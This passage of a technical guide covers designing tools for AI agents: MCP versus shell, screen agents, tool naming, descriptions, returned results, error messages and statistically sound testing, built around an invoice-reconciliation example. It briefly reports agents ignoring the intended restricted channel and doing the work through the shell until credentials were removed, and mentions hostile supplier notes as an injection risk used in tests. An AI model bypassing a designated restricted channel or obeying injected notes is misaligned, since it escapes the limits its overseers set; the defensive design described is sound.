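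The way a scaffold delivers tool descriptions may explain part of the token use. If each of the 44 schemas takes 200 tokens, a scaffold that sends them all on each of 20 turns sends 176,000 tokens of descriptions. Hermes, one of the five scaffolds with MCP, instead sent seven schemas per request, two of which let the model look up and call the rest. Its completed MCP runs used a median of 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for the other four scaffolds. Only Hermes worked this way, so Alier Forment and colleagues could not separate the effect of this delivery method from the effects of Hermes's other features.

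They also found that agents often ignored the intended channel. In 21 early runs with MCP connected, only six used MCP tools exclusively, and six did all the work through the shell. Naming the channel in the instructions made little difference. After the researchers removed the shell's credentials, the agents could no longer use it to reach the repository. This supports closing every other route when one restricted tool is meant to send the totals.

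The three studies reach different conclusions because they varied different things. Shi and colleagues changed only how a model writes an action, and the better notation depended on the model and the task. Bechard and colleagues compared a terminal that could reach a whole API with tool catalogues that lacked many of the necessary operations, so the terminal won by a wide margin. In Alier Forment and colleagues' GitHub task, both channels could do everything required, so they were equally successful, and the rest of the scaffold determined most of the cost. These results don't support a general rule that MCP is better or worse than the command line.

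### Savings from calling tools in code

Having the agent write programs can reduce cost in two ways. The model no longer needs every tool description in its input, because the program can load the ones it uses. Intermediate results can also stay out of the model's history, as in the earlier example of 40 invoices.

Anthropic, which introduced MCP, claims that models use substantially fewer tokens when they write code that calls MCP tools. Alier Forment and colleagues point out that this claim comes from an engineering report, not a controlled comparison. The measured evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared Python with a plain shell in a code-repair experiment and report 56.3% fewer tokens and 41.6% fewer steps at a similar success rate.

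The weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, also became less consistent when it wrote Python. The agents in this experiment used Python to search and edit files, and did not call a business system's tools. The saving could be larger when reconciling invoices, which repeats the same operation many times, but a firm would have to measure it.

### When only the screen is available

Some accounting packages have no API or tools that the firm can use, so the agent has to operate the software through the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to follow a guide, match receipts in an inbox with bank charges, find personal details in an earlier claim, notice an email that arrives partway through, and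 ask the user about an inconsistency.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Their partial scores were 54.8% and 49.5%. The partial score gives credit for each condition that the final state satisfies, with about 27 conditions per task. An invoice agent could match every payment, send the auditor raw rows and still get a high partial score, so the accountant should judge the agent by full completion.

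The agents lost track of stated restrictions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They rarely failed because of basic screen control. They completed none of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes. On the older version of OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5%.

Long screen tasks are also expensive. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, which works out to roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. It scored best when it could send several actions in one turn, which cut the average number of turns from 190 to 103.

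These figures are from June 2026, and companies have since released newer models. They also don't measure clicking alone, because all the agents received screenshots but could open a terminal on the desktop. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, and it did worse when a restriction appeared only on the screen.

### Websites that offer their own tools

A supplier's website could spare the agent much of this clicking by offering tools itself, and WebMCP is a proposed standard for doing so. The site's developer writes ordinary JavaScript functions, and the browser presents them to an agent in MCP's format (Brosset, 2026, *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*). For example, a function could return invoice 4471, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right row. Developers can also annotate the forms on a page, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP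 in developers hands at last* (2026).

The agent and the user can share the same page while this happens. *Intent to Experiment*, the notice in which Chrome's developers proposed the trial, describes WebMCP as working through the site's own interface, so that the site, the agent and the user share the same context. An accountant with the page open could therefore watch the invoice appear, which she couldn't do if the agent contacted the supplier's server directly.

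WebMCP is still experimental. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts the specification (Web Platform DX, *navigator.modelContext*). In May 2026 Google announced a public trial in Chrome 149 that lets websites use WebMCP with real visitors. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the trial runs through Chrome 156 and that the function developers call has moved from navigator.modelContext to document.modelContext, which affected existing code. The Chrome for Developers (2026) documentation, last updated on 7 October 2026, still warns that WebMCP may change.

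One purpose of the trial is to test Google's promise of faster and more reliable agents. Chrome's developers plan to measure tool use and delays. For now, a firm can't count on its suppliers' sites to offer such tools, so it needs another way for its agents to use the sites that don't.

### Choosing a channel for the invoices

The accountant's firm should first list the operations the job needs and check which channels offer them. If the accounting package has a good API, a terminal or a program is likely to be the cheapest way to read and match the invoices. The firm can give that channel read-only credentials and have the agent send totals only through the restricted tool. The screen is useful for the few operations that no other channel offers.

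The choice also affects what the accountant can follow. She can recognise a click on a familiar page more easily than a line of shell, but hundreds of clicks are hard to watch. A program is quick to read if she knows the language, though the trace may not show its effects on individual invoices.

| Channel | Reliability | Cost | Coverage | What a supervisor can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and clicks | High on short tasks; at best 20.6% full completion on *OSWorld 2.0* | Usually the highest, with many turns | Almost anything a person can do on the screen | Each step on a familiar page, but often hundreds of steps |
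| Accessibility tree | Close to the terminal in the tests by Bechard and colleagues, where agents also had screenshots; depends on good labels | High on large pages | Pages with labelled elements | The page and the name of each element used |
| Named tools over MCP | Good if the right tool exists; poor with an incomplete catalogue | Low to high, depending on how the scaffold sends descriptions | Only operations that somebody has built | The name and inputs of each call |
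| Command line | Good with strong models; weaker ones make more syntax errors | Usually low in a small scaffold | Whatever the API and installed programs allow | Exact commands, readable mainly to programmers |
| Programs that call tools | Similar to the shell for strong models; less consistent for a weak one | Lowest for repetitive work | Whatever the program can call | The code and its printed output; single records only if the program or tools log them |

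## Writing the tools and what they return

The accountant's firm needs tools that read invoices and a restricted one that sends totals. For each tool, a developer has to decide what operation it performs, how much it does in one call, what to call it, what inputs it takes, how to describe it, what it returns and what it reports when it fails. The quick alternative is to generate one tool for every operation in the accounting package's API. Suppose the firm's developer tries this first and gets 40 tools, including these five:

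| Tool | Description | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| get_inv | Gets invoice data | id |
| list_inv_lines | Returns lines | params |
| pmt_query | Execute payment query | q |
| export | (none) | id, type |
| send_file | Sends a file | path, to |

A programmer who knew the package could work with these tools, but an agent reconciling September's accounts has to guess what `export` produces and what to put in `q`. If it calls `list_inv_lines`, it gets all 2,000 invoice lines, with a long code where each supplier's name should be.

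### The same tasks in old and new software

Controlled evidence on tool design is scarce, and researchers who write several versions of an interface for an experiment tend to build in their own ideas about what agents need. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) used versions that already existed. They tested an agent on four successive releases of six desktop programs: Writer and Impress for documents and slides, Inkscape for drawing, Blender for 3D scenes, QGIS for maps and FreeCAD for engineering design. They kept the model, scaffold, time limit and tasks the same and changed only the installed release. The agent wrote code for each program's software development kit (SDK), the programming interface meant for developers, instead of using the screen.

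The benchmark has 255 tasks, all of them possible in every release, and a script checks the file the agent saves. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes, which is a lenient measure. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would solve 87.5% of tasks by this measure, but would pass all three attempts on only 12.5%.

In all six programs, both models succeeded more often with the newest release than with the oldest. In QGIS, which improved most, success rose from 33% to 65% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 41% to 69% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Impress, it rose from 33% to 52% with Claude and from 40% to 58% with DeepSeek. The programs' developers had made the changes between releases for people, not for agents.

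Wu and colleagues read the agents' runs to find out why, and identified two properties that had improved. One is *discoverability*, which is how easily an agent can find an operation while it works and learn to use it. Older releases of FreeCAD stored a model's reusable measurements as named spreadsheet cells, while a later one stored them in their own object, where the agent can see them. In QGIS, the built-in description of each function grew by an average of 20%.

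*Granularity* is how closely an operation matches something a user wants to do. One task was for an agent to colour a map of countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven bands and assemble them through a long chain of calls, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that creates all the bands from the width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

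Among QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, the average number of SDK operations fell from 30.4 to 21.2. DeepSeek's count rose by 4%, even though its success rate improved nearly as much as Haiku's. DeepSeek spent 31% fewer turns exploring the SDK, while Haiku's exploration did not change. The two models seem to have benefited from different improvements. Training may also explain part of the gains, since a model that has mostly seen recent code could write calls that don't exist in an old release.

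The third property, *observability*, is whether the agent can inspect a result in the same terms in which it made the change. Wu and colleagues found gaps in every release. For example, QGIS has a command to set the angle of a fill pattern but none to read it. In 581 runs, the agent reported that it had finished, but the saved file failed the check. The agent had read back its work in 416 of them, so being able to see a result does not guarantee that an agent will notice what is wrong with it.

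### An interface generated for the agent

Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, a system that generates a new set of commands for an installed program. It collects possible operations from the running program's registered functions, objects and menus, and a language model writes a call for each. ANIS runs each call, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if its effect is still there. Where it can, it pairs each command that changes a property with one that reads that property. It groups the commands by the kind of object they act on, and the agent sees short summaries until it requests a full specification. Generating the commands took 17 to 36 hours per program.

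These *atomic commands* each do one thing. ANIS also detects sequences of commands that recur in at least three requests. If a model judges that a sequence serves a common purpose, ANIS replays it on a clean file and, if the result is correct, offers it as a single *goal-level command*. One of these creates a print layout in QGIS and adds the map, legend, scale bar and title, a task that had taken five operations.

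The evaluation used 368 tasks in eight programs and again counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts passed. It included CLI-Anything, an existing system that generates command-line interfaces.

| Interface | Success, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Success, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
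| ANIS, atomic commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with goal-level commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

The atomic commands cut token use by about 73%, a much clearer gain than the 3.8-point rise in success rate, which amounts to about 14 tasks. Wu and colleagues derived the goal-level commands from runs on a set of tasks, then tested them on the same tasks. When they held back 110 tasks for a fairer test, the goal-level commands raised the number solved from 64 to 67, which could easily be chance.

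Missing operations caused the most failures. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of CLI-Anything's failures to commands it lacked, and ServiceNow's incomplete tools led to similar failures. ANIS had the same problem to a lesser extent in FreeCAD, where DeepSeek's success rate was 96.8% with the SDK but 77.4% with ANIS. Many FreeCAD operations work only after the user has set up linked sketches and other objects, and ANIS could not always reproduce those conditions when it tested a command.

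To measure the value of observability, Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use commands that read a file's state. DeepSeek's success rate dropped from 72.3% to 60.3%. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without the reading commands, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees and was told the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way. The largest drop, 30 points, was in the spreadsheet program Calc. An agent that cannot read a spreadsheet's cells is at a disadvantage even before it changes anything, so this drop reflects the loss of both reading the cells before an edit and checking them afterwards.

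Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% of the tasks with the plain SDK, more than DeepSeek did with the best generated interface. Wu and colleagues did not test ANIS with a model that strong, but the code-repair experiments suggest that it would improve the success rate less than it does for weaker models.

### Choosing the operations and their size

Anthropic's September 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* gives advice on every step of writing a tool. It reports what worked when the company revised its own tools but mostly doesn't say how much each change helped, so its principles carry less weight than the experiments.

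Anthropic's first recommendation is to build a few tools around the tasks people will give the agent. For example, with a tool that searches contacts, the model doesn't have to read the whole list. Anthropic says a common error is to wrap every API operation as a separate tool.

The next choice is how much each tool should do. Anthropic suggests merging steps that usually follow one another. For example, a single schedule_event tool can replace tools that list users, list events and create an event. The same chain of calls keeps appearing in the traces if tools are too small, and the agent tries workarounds or gives up if they are too large or too few. ANIS avoids some of these problems by keeping the small commands and adding a merged command only after a sequence of them has recurred.

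For the invoices, the developer could replace the 40 generated tools with four:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| find_invoice_mismatches | Compares a month's invoices with the payments and lists the differences |
| read_invoice | Returns the lines of one invoice |
| search_payments | Finds payments by supplier, amount or date |
| send_totals_to_auditor | Calculates a month's totals and emails them to the auditor on file |

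If the developer merged the tools further, into one that reconciles the month and emails the auditor, nobody could look at the mismatches before the totals went out.

### Limiting what the model sees at once

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) surveyed 1,470 MCP servers, the programs through which services offer their tools, and found that most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. An agent connected to several services can easily have far more than four tools. Microsoft cites OpenAI's advice to aim for fewer than 20 at a time, which OpenAI calls a soft suggestion. Claude Code has about 20, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). Its developers set a high bar for adding another, because each new tool gives the model one more option to consider.

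Models pick the wrong tool more often when they have too many to choose from. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small, older models. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose correctly 98.4% of the time from 10 tools and 88.2% from 100. Current models probably lose less accuracy, but the tool definitions still take up room in the context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of five services whose 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the agent starts work.

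One remedy is to let the agent look up tools when it needs them, as the Hermes scaffold does. In Anthropic's version, the model always sees its most-used tools and searches the names and descriptions of the rest. In one example, this reduced the starting input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, but only from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported these results while announcing its own product. Searching adds a step, so Anthropic sees less benefit when the agent has fewer than ten tools or uses all its tools in every session.

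The number of tools a search returns also matters. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, and 87.1% of the time when the list always had five tools. On a catalogue of 3,251 tools, however, the variable-length lists included the right tool slightly less often than the fixed-length ones (61.9% against 64.7%).

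*Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of searching a catalogue of nearly 47,000 operations. Searching with the user's own words worked better when the request needed one tool. When it needed several, the agent did better if the model first wrote down the tools it expected to need and the system searched for those. The extra planning call roughly doubled the cost.

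Developers can also hold back instructions until the agent needs them, which is called *progressive disclosure*. The model in Claude Code could not answer questions about Claude Code itself. Users rarely asked such questions, so adding the answers to the model's standing instructions would have taken up room in every session for little benefit. The developers first gave the model a link to the documentation, but it loaded long passages to find a one-sentence answer. They then added a second agent that searches the documentation in its own context window and returns only the answer. Claude Code can also open files of instructions called skills, which can point to further files. The accountant's firm could keep its rules for foreign-currency invoices in such a file, and the agent would open it only when such an invoice arrived.

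Giving agents more instructions may not help them. Wu and colleagues gave agents the programs' official documentation and required them to consult it when unsure. Across four models, the change in success ranged from −1.9 to +1.4 points. Haiku used 36.2% of its tokens on exploration with the extra documentation, up from 28.8% without it. A page written for the task may work better than a full manual, but this test did not compare the two.

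### Names and inputs

A tool's name should distinguish it from every other tool the agent can see. When names are unclear, a typical error is to perform the right operation on the wrong service. Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool named "search". If an agent is connected to two of these servers, some scaffolds stop with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to tell the tools apart. Anthropic recommends such prefixes, as in asana_search and jira_search for two project-management services. It found that whether the service's name came at the start or the end made a noticeable difference, but the better position depended on the model.

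Small models seem especially sensitive to wording. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tests a method that renames tools to suit the model that will use them. Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly among similar tools 65.7% of the time with the new names, compared with 45.3% with a method that rewrote the descriptions instead. Neither method was best for every model.

An input's name should make clear what belongs in it. Anthropic prefers user_id to user, since "user" could mean a name, an email address or a number. Dates often cause trouble. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a share-price tool whose description lists "start and end" as an alternative to a period but never defines them as inputs. A model asked about last March uses the period instead and fetches several years of prices. When another version of the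 tool provides start_date and end_date, each with a stated format, the model requests only the dates it needs. The first version produces no error message, so the fault shows up only as slow answers and high costs.

Typed inputs let the software reject a call with the wrong form, but a correctly formed call can still be the wrong one to make. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared free-form documentation with formal input definitions. In this small pilot with one local model, the definitions reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones. The model completed no tasks under any condition.

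Limiting what a tool accepts can make some mistakes impossible. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths after it moved to another folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the errors stopped. Similarly, send_totals_to_auditor accepts only a month as input, so the agent can't choose a recipient or add an attachment.

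### Descriptions

Anthropic suggests describing a tool the way you would to a new colleague, including the specialised terms and query formats that experienced staff already know. It contrasts query_db_orders, described as "Execute order query", with search_customer_orders, whose description lists what the agent can search by and what comes back. A description should also make clear whether the tool changes anything. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists unclear boundaries of this kind among the faults that can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, skip a necessary one or claim to have used a tool when it hasn't.

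Most published tool descriptions have faults. Hasan and colleagues used a model to grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found at least one fault in 97.1% of them. The tool's purpose was unclear in 56%. Other common faults were unstated limits, no guidance on when to use the tool, and unexplained inputs.

Hasan and colleagues then had a model fill in everything that was missing. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps, and performance fell in one in six cases. Shorter versions often did as well as the full ones, although no combination of parts was best for every model and subject. A developer should therefore add a missing part only when the agent's mistakes show that it is needed.

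The evidence on example calls is mixed. Anthropic reports that adding them to tool definitions raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in internal tests with complicated inputs. Hasan and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed examples, and OpenAI warns that examples may hurt its reasoning models. They are probably most useful when a tool has many optional inputs that depend on one another. The invoice tools are simpler, so a sample value for the date is enough:

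```
find_invoice_mismatches

This tool compares each supplier invoice dated in one month with the payments recorded against it, and lists the invoices where the amounts differ. It changes nothing. It is the first tool to use when reconciling a month, and read_invoice shows the lines of a single invoice. Credit notes reduce the invoice they name. Invoices paid in cash appear as unpaid, because this system does not record cash.

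Inputs
  month (text, required): YYYY-MM, for example 2026-09.
  supplier_name (text, optional): full name as printed on the invoice.
    Leave out to check all suppliers.
  detail (optional): "concise" (default) gives the invoice number,
    supplier and both amounts. "detailed" adds payment numbers, dates
    and the supplier's notes.
  start_at (whole number, optional): first mismatch to show. Default 1.

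Returns up to 20 mismatches, largest difference first, and the total
number found.
```

MCP also lets developers mark a tool as destructive in a separate label that software can read.

### Results

A tool's result should contain what the agent needs for its next decision and little else. Anthropic advises replacing opaque identifiers with readable names. It found that this significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks because the model invented fewer details. Even numbering from zero worked better than long random codes.

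Sometimes the agent also needs the codes to pass to another tool. Anthropic's solution is an input that lets the agent choose between a concise and a detailed reply. In its example from the messaging service Slack, the detailed reply took 206 tokens and the concise one, which left out the identifiers, took 72. For the invoices, the concise setting also leaves out suppliers' notes, which the matching doesn't need, so a hostile note reaches the model only if the agent asks for more detail or opens that invoice.

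Tools can also return information that the agent would otherwise have to work out. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent at Netflix revise the tools for a set of customer-service tasks without changing the customer-service agent. One telephone-company tool reported how much data a customer had used and the plan's limit, and the revised version also reported how much data was left.

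Changing both the tools' descriptions and their code, which controls the results and errors, raised success on the telephone tasks from 29.5% to 36.75%. Changing only the descriptions raised it to 31.2%, an increase that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the description-only version also started with less information about past runs. The revised tools did not improve success on retail tasks. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different models, the average gain on the telephone tasks also disappeared, so a change that helps one agent may not help others that share the tool.

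Long results need a limit. In Microsoft's survey the median reply was 98 tokens, but one tool returned an average of 557,766, more than many models can take in at once. Claude Code limits replies to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic recommends filters and pages, and a note with any shortened result that explains how to get the rest. Without such a note, the agent may treat the first page as the whole answer. A shortened result for September could look like this, with 18 of its 20 rows left out here:

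```
2026-09: 400 invoices checked, 62 do not match their payments.
Showing 1 to 20, largest difference first.

invoice   supplier          invoiced        paid
4502      Harbour Print       960.00        0.00
4471      O'Neill Ltd       1,840.00    1,480.00
...
42 mismatches not shown. For the next 20, call again with start_at 21.
To check one supplier, set supplier_name.
```

The scaffold needs to leave a similar note when it removes old results from the history. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the scaffold replaced each old result with a one-line note of how many lines and characters it had removed, so the model could tell that something had been there.

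A tool that changes something should return the new state in the same terms as the request. For example, send_totals_to_auditor could return the recipient, the time and the totals it sent. If it returned only "OK", the agent couldn't confirm from the response what was sent or to whom.

### Errors

An error message should describe what went wrong and what the agent can try next. Many tools don't make the first clear. MCP has a flag that marks a result as an error, but in Microsoft's survey, a model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag described errors. The agent may then mistake a failure for an answer. One web search tool returned only "error: job" when it failed. Another gave the agent unusable advice, to retry with "0 or fewer IDs".

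Anthropic recommends specific corrections, with an example of a valid input where that helps. Suppose the agent asks for mismatches from "ONeill", without the apostrophe. The generated tools might return "Error 400: bad request", and the agent would have to guess whether the fault lay in the name, the month or the connection. The new tool could return this:

```
No supplier is named "ONeill". The closest match is "O'Neill Ltd", with
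3 invoices in 2026-09. Call again with supplier_name "O'Neill Ltd".
```

For a search, the tool could reasonably correct the name itself and save a turn. But if two suppliers had similar names, a silent correction could give the agent the wrong firm's invoices. For an action with outside effects, the message also has to make clear whether the action took effect. If the mail server stops responding and the message is only "Timed out", the agent has to risk either sending the totals twice or not sending them at all.

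An agent that gets a poor error message usually repeats the same call. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* counts identical calls. When they keep failing in the same way, it notifies the model and suggests getting more context or reconsidering the plan. This limits wasted calls, but a developer who sees these repeated failures should first check the message the tool returned.

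### What the two sets of invoice tools cost

The number of tokens each set uses can only be estimated. In Anthropic's example, GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, or roughly 740 each. At that rate, the 40 generated tools would take 29,600. The invoice lines add the 40,000 estimated earlier, and 400 payments of the same length add 8,000. Before comparing any invoices with payments, the agent would therefore have 77,600 tokens in its context, about 60% of a 128,000-token window.

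The definition of find_invoice_mismatches takes roughly 350 tokens in MCP's format, so four tools of that length take 1,400. Listing all 62 mismatches takes four calls and about 1,600 tokens, with 20 tokens per row and 80 for the text around each page. If the agent then opens ten invoices at 300 tokens each, the total is about 6,000 tokens, one-thirteenth of the total with the generated tools. Over 20 turns, the definitions alone take 592,000 tokens for the generated tools and 28,000 for the new ones.

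Most of this saving comes from offering fewer tools and doing the matching in software, and very little from better wording. An agent that wrote its own matching program could save a similar amount on results.

The smaller set of tools has its own risks. It has no tool for correcting a payment recorded against the wrong supplier, so the agent can only report the problem. The rule for credit notes is now part of find_invoice_mismatches, and if the developer got it wrong, the list will be wrong every month. An agent that read every line might have noticed the mistake, but this one sees only the invoices the tool reports as mismatched.

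## Testing and revising the agent's interface

The developer has replaced 40 generated tools with four, but nobody has yet watched an agent use them. Anthropic recommends building a quick prototype, trying the tools by hand, and then running an agent on a set of test tasks before and after each change. It warns that teams without such tests wait for complaints and can't tell a real decline from random variation.

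### Tasks with a checkable outcome

"Show the lines of invoice 4471" is a weak test task because it needs only one call, the request already contains the only input, and almost any set of tools would pass. A stronger task is "O'Neill Ltd says we underpaid it in September. Find out why, check whether the same thing happened to anyone else, and send the auditor the month's totals." The agent has to find the invoice, search the payments, work out the cause and look for it elsewhere before it sends anything. Anthropic gives a similar pair. The weak task is to search the payment logs for a stated event and customer number. In the strong one, a customer was charged three times for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and any other customers affected.

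Each task needs an outcome that a program can check. For the O'Neill task, the developer makes a copy of September's accounts and plants the cause, a payment of 360.00 recorded against a supplier with a similar name. The developer then adds the same fault to two other invoices. The checker confirms that the agent's answer contains the three invoice numbers, then opens a test mailbox to confirm that the auditor received the correct totals and nothing else. Some copies can include a hostile supplier's note, so the mailbox check also tests the accountant's restriction.

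A checker shouldn't fail an answer for writing 1480 instead of 1,480.00, or for reaching the right result through an unexpected series of calls. Anthropic suggests using a model to judge answers when a simple comparison isn't enough.

### Changing only the tools

Every run should start from a fresh copy of the accounts, with the same model, instructions, scaffold and limits. The test computer can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on the same tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Strict limits killed some runs, while generous ones gave the agent enough memory to install large software packages. Terminal-Bench has since used this method to set the limits for its own tasks.

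The developer should also divide the tasks into a development set and a *held-out set*. She revises the tools based on the development runs and uses the held-out tasks only to measure the result. Otherwise she may fit the tools to the tasks she has studied. If she reads a held-out run and changes a tool because of it, that task belongs in the development set from then on.

Tests should record more than whether the agent succeeds. Anthropic also tracks tool calls, errors, tokens and running time, which can show where a tool needs work even when the agent completes the task.

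### Reading traces for design faults

The counts help the developer decide which traces to read first. These are some common patterns and changes to try:

| Pattern in the traces | Likely fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same three calls in the same order | The tools are too small | Merge them |
| Page after page of one result | The pages are too short or a filter is missing | Longer pages or a new filter |
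| Many rejected inputs | The input's name or format is unclear | A clearer description or an example |
| The same failed call again and again | The error message gives no way forward | State what to try next |
| A useful tool that the agent never calls | Its name or description hides its purpose | Rewrite them |

Some faults produce no errors. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, the model needlessly added "2025" to its queries, which biased the results and lowered performance. Anthropic found the problem by examining the calls and corrected it by improving the tool's description. An invoice agent could make a similar mistake by calling find_invoice_mismatches for 2025-09 instead of 2026-09 and getting a plausible list from the wrong year.

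Anthropic also asks its test agents to write down their reasoning and comments on the tools. These comments can be useful, but an agent may leave out what confused it, so the developer still has to compare them with the tool calls and results.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the developer changes a description and the success rate rises by three points. SWE-agent's results show how little that may mean. On 300 tasks, the full interface solved 18%, or 54 tasks, and the version without the syntax check solved 15%, or 45. The *standard error* of the difference is the typical amount by which chance alone would shift it. If the two results came from independent samples of tasks, it would be

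√(0.18 × 0.82 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.030,

or 3 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error, and by convention researchers want about two before they rule out chance. The gap between the full interface and the shell-only agent, which solved 11%, is about 2.4 standard errors, so the evidence for the interface as a whole is much better than the evidence for the syntax check.

The developer can also work out in advance how many tasks she needs. A common standard is 80% *power*, which means that the test would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, detecting a change from 15% to 18% takes

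(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.03² ≈ 2,400

tasks for each version. Even the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, is slightly too small.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number. Much of the uncertainty in the calculation above comes from the chance that one version gets easier tasks than the other. With shared tasks, those that both versions solve or both fail cancel out, leaving only the tasks where the results differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which compares how many tasks only the first version solved with how many only the second solved. If the versions disagree on *d* tasks, the standard error of the difference between those two counts is about √*d*.

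SWE-agent's developers ran the full interface six times on the 300 tasks, which gives a rough estimate of *d*. A single run solved 17.9% of the tasks on average, and at least one of two runs solved 23.9%, so two runs of the same interface disagreed on about 12% of tasks, or 36. If two different versions disagreed equally often, the standard error would be six tasks, or 2 points, and the test would need about 1,000 tasks instead of 2,400. It would need more if the versions disagreed more often.

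Tasks that share data provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. If the developer writes ten tasks about September's accounts, something unusual in that month could affect all ten. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for such groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was three times as large as the unadjusted one.

Testing many versions of an interface makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. If eight independent comparisons are each tested at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

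### What repeated runs add

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Each setup ran ten times on all 500 tasks, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup.

Turning down the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, didn't stop runs from diverging. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. One agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

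Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the variation typical of their experiments, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each version on the full benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These calculations account only for randomness between runs. Repeated runs can show that one version is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on different ones.

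Repeats and extra tasks thus reduce different kinds of uncertainty. In one of Miller's examples, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because the test would still have only 198 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing results task by task and averaging over many runs can reveal differences several times smaller.

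Repeated runs also show whether a good result is dependable. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen's runs varied so much that its best was not reproducible.

A firm may have only 60 test tasks. If two versions get different results on a fifth of them, one run of each can reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points. A small test can still detect changes in token use, because a better tool can cut it by more than half, well beyond the usual variation between runs. A developer can also correct a plainly wrong tool description without a significance test, then use the test tasks to check for any large loss elsewhere.

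### Interfaces revised by agents

A model can do much of this revision. Anthropic's engineers paste the traces from their test runs into Claude Code, which finds faults and rewrites many tools at once. Anthropic reports gains on held-out tasks, even over tools its researchers had written by hand. But in the Netflix experiment, the average gain from the revised customer-service tools disappeared when other models used them.

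In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle. Their system, Agent S4, uses a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, as both a *task agent*, which operates a computer by writing code, and a *meta-agent*, which rewrites the library of functions that this code can call. The starting library has 15 basic functions, such as taking a screenshot or listing browser tabs.

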